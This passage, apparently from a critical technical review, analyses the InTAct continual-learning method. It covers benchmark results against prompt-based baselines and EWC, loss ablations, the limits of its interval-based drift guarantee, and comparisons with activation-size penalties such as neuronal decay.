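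|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 47.10 | 51.83 | 65.20 | 57.82 | 55.49 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 54.85 | 57.11 | 69.01 | 65.27 | 61.56 |
| KA-Prompt | 62.91 | 66.51 | 85.43 | 70.35 | 71.30 |
| KA-Prompt with InTAct | 62.96 | 67.90 | 85.75 | 70.94 | 71.89 |

InTAct combined with KA-Prompt scored 16.4 points above EWC, but KA-Prompt alone scored 15.8 points above it. InTAct can account for only the remaining 0.59 points, and most of that gain is on ImageNet-R.

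The gains were much larger on three other prompt-based methods:

| Method | DomainNet | With InTAct | ImageNet-R | With InTAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 48.4 | 53.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| DualPrompt | 50.9 | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.9 |
| CODA-Prompt | 52.5 | 56.7 | 61.2 | 74.2 |

These improvements range from 4.1 to 13.0 points. Krukowski and colleagues suggest that KA-Prompt gained less because it already keeps a running average of its classifier's weights, which reduces drift there. This is plausible, and if it is right, this simple averaging achieves much of what the drift loss does. Tuning may also have contributed to the improvements. The three base methods used settings chosen for class-incremental learning, while Krukowski and colleagues tuned the strengths of InTAct's losses on each benchmark.

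InTAct's computational overhead is small. With KA-Prompt, it used 4% more memory and 21% more time per training batch, mainly because feature consistency requires running the previous model as well. InTAct doesn't slow the finished classifier.

### Which losses produce the gain

Krukowski and colleagues removed the losses from the CODA-Prompt version on ImageNet-R, one at a time and in pairs. Among single losses, removing the drift loss lowered accuracy the most, by 3.48 points. Removing the feature consistency loss lowered it by 1.79 points, compactness by 0.95 and alignment by 0.47. They conclude that the drift loss is the main reason the method preserves old knowledge.

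The results for pairs make this less clear:

| Losses in use | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (CODA-Prompt alone) | 61.2 |
| Feature consistency and alignment | 65.8 |
| Compactness and alignment | 70.7 |
| Drift and feature consistency | 73.1 |
| All four | 74.2 |

Compactness and alignment together produced 9.5 of the 13.0 points, although neither limits how much the classifier or an individual image's vector changes. The two losses that do limit these changes produced 11.9 points without compactness or alignment. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the interval bound, since either pair can produce most of it. The drift loss still seems useful, because adding it to the other losses gains about three points.

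The experiments don't include CODA-Prompt with an ordinary weight penalty on its classifier, which would have been the most informative comparison. They do include a version in which HINT generates the classifier's weights, but it scored 41.4% on ImageNet-R and 52.0% on DomainNet, below CODA-Prompt alone on both. Outperforming it is therefore only weak evidence about weight protection.

In the class-incremental setting, InTAct also outperformed EWC and Learning without Forgetting in small fully connected networks. On Split MNIST, InTAct reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for EWC and 28.6% for Learning without Forgetting. These scores are low. In their own papers, InterContiNet and HINT reached 40.7% and 55.4% on the same benchmark with networks of the same size. Differences in training probably explain some of the gap, because Learning without Forgetting also scored much higher (49.4%)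 in the InterContiNet experiments. On Split CIFAR-10, InTAct outperformed EWC by less than one point.

### Drift under EWC remains unmeasured

Krukowski and colleagues suggest that EWC may score low on the domain benchmarks because weight penalties fail to preserve features when the type of image changes. But those scores measure accuracy, and low accuracy is weak evidence that features have moved.

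The InTAct paper measured activation drift directly only on Split MNIST, in a small fully connected network, and compared InTAct only with Learning without Forgetting. As the networks learned later digits, the hidden activations for old images kept moving under Learning without Forgetting. With InTAct they moved at first and then largely levelled off. This is good evidence that InTAct's losses together reduce drift, but the experiment did not test whether EWC would have allowed more drift than InTAct.

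### What the guarantee leaves out

In the prompt-based experiments, the theorem applies to each classifier layer separately, not to the whole network. It assumes that old images still produce vectors in or near the box, which depends on the other losses and is not guaranteed.

To test this assumption, Krukowski and colleagues passed evaluation images from all earlier tasks through the final CODA-Prompt model. For each task, between 96.1% and 97.0% of activations lay within their units' intervals. For the first task, this share had risen from 90.3% just after training.

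Old activations can drift a long way while coverage stays high. In the box [0, 1] by [2, 4], an old activation vector could move from (0, 2) to the opposite corner, (1, 4), and still count as fully covered. A growing box also raises coverage without any improvement in stability. The box hardly grew in the later tasks, so part of the rise came from old activations moving further inside it, which is also a form of drift, though probably a harmless one.

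The percentages also count single activations, not whole vectors. If 3% of 768 activations fall outside their intervals, an old image is outside the box along about 23 units on average. If an image is outside by a tenth of the interval's width along each of those units, the theorem's limit for it is more than four times the limit inside the box.

The limit also depends on how small the drift loss becomes. ImageNet-R has 200 classes, and the chosen $\lambda$ was 0.001. To guarantee that no logit changes by more than 1 inside the box, the loss must be at most 0.001/200 = 0.000005. In the ImageNet-R tests, weaker drift penalties gave higher accuracy, so the most accurate settings do not give the strongest guarantee. The limit also covers only the change since the previous task. Over 14 further tasks, the changes could add up to 14 times the limit for one task, whereas InterContiNet's guarantee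 holds for the rest of training.

### How a growing box uses up plasticity

The same weight change produces a larger drift loss when the box is wider. On ImageNet-R, the average interval width grew from 3.28 after the first task to 4.20 after the fifteenth. If every interval had grown by this proportion, the part of the drift loss that depends on width would be 64% larger for the same update.

Most of the growth came early. The average width was 4.10 after five tasks, and over the 30 tasks of ImageNet-Mix it hardly increased after the tenth. This is reassuring for long sequences of similar tasks. More varied tasks could widen the box much more, because here the classes stayed the same throughout and the alignment loss kept the tasks' features similar.

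Too large a box reduced accuracy in experiments that varied the percentiles. On ImageNet-R, accuracy was 71.4% when the intervals included every value, 74.2% when they left out 5% of the values at each end, and 74.7% at the tightest setting, which apparently left out a quarter at each end. Protecting only the middle half of each unit's values thus worked at least as well as protecting nearly all of them, which is another sign that the formal coverage of old activations doesn't determine accuracy.

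The cumulative box also includes combinations of activations that no task used. It is only about 1.13 times as wide along each unit as the boxes of the separate tasks, but over 768 units the difference compounds, and the separate boxes fill less than one part in $10^{39}$ of its volume. Plasticity falls far less than this figure might suggest, because the drift loss depends on widths and not on volume. Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that a box may fit the old activations poorly and propose looking for more flexible shapes.

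### Penalties on the size of activations

Some methods penalise large activations instead of changes in activations. Neuronal decay, which Malashin and Mikhalkova proposed in 2024, adds the sum of the absolute or squared activations to the loss. The aim is to solve each task with few active units and leave the rest free for later tasks. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) examines a similar penalty on absolute activations, along with Memory Aware Synapses, which protects the weights already in use.

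Such a penalty contains no record of old activations, so it can't keep them fixed. In the fruit network, the squared penalty for the original grapefruit is 3² + 1² = 10. The harmful update lowers it to 8.98 and the harmless one raises it to 12.21, so the penalty favours the update that causes forgetting.

Neuronal decay, which pulls activations towards zero, can make learning less disruptive. Zhankov (2025), in *I Fought the Low*, trained a small network on digits at three rotations, replaying all the old data throughout. Even with full replay, accuracy on old tasks drops briefly when a new task begins. At the start of the third task, neuronal decay reduced the drop on the first task from 16.4 points to 5.5, but it lowered final average accuracy from 97.7% to 97.0%. Without replay, it reduced forgetting only a little. InTAct's compactness loss is similar but pulls activations towards their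 mean instead of zero.
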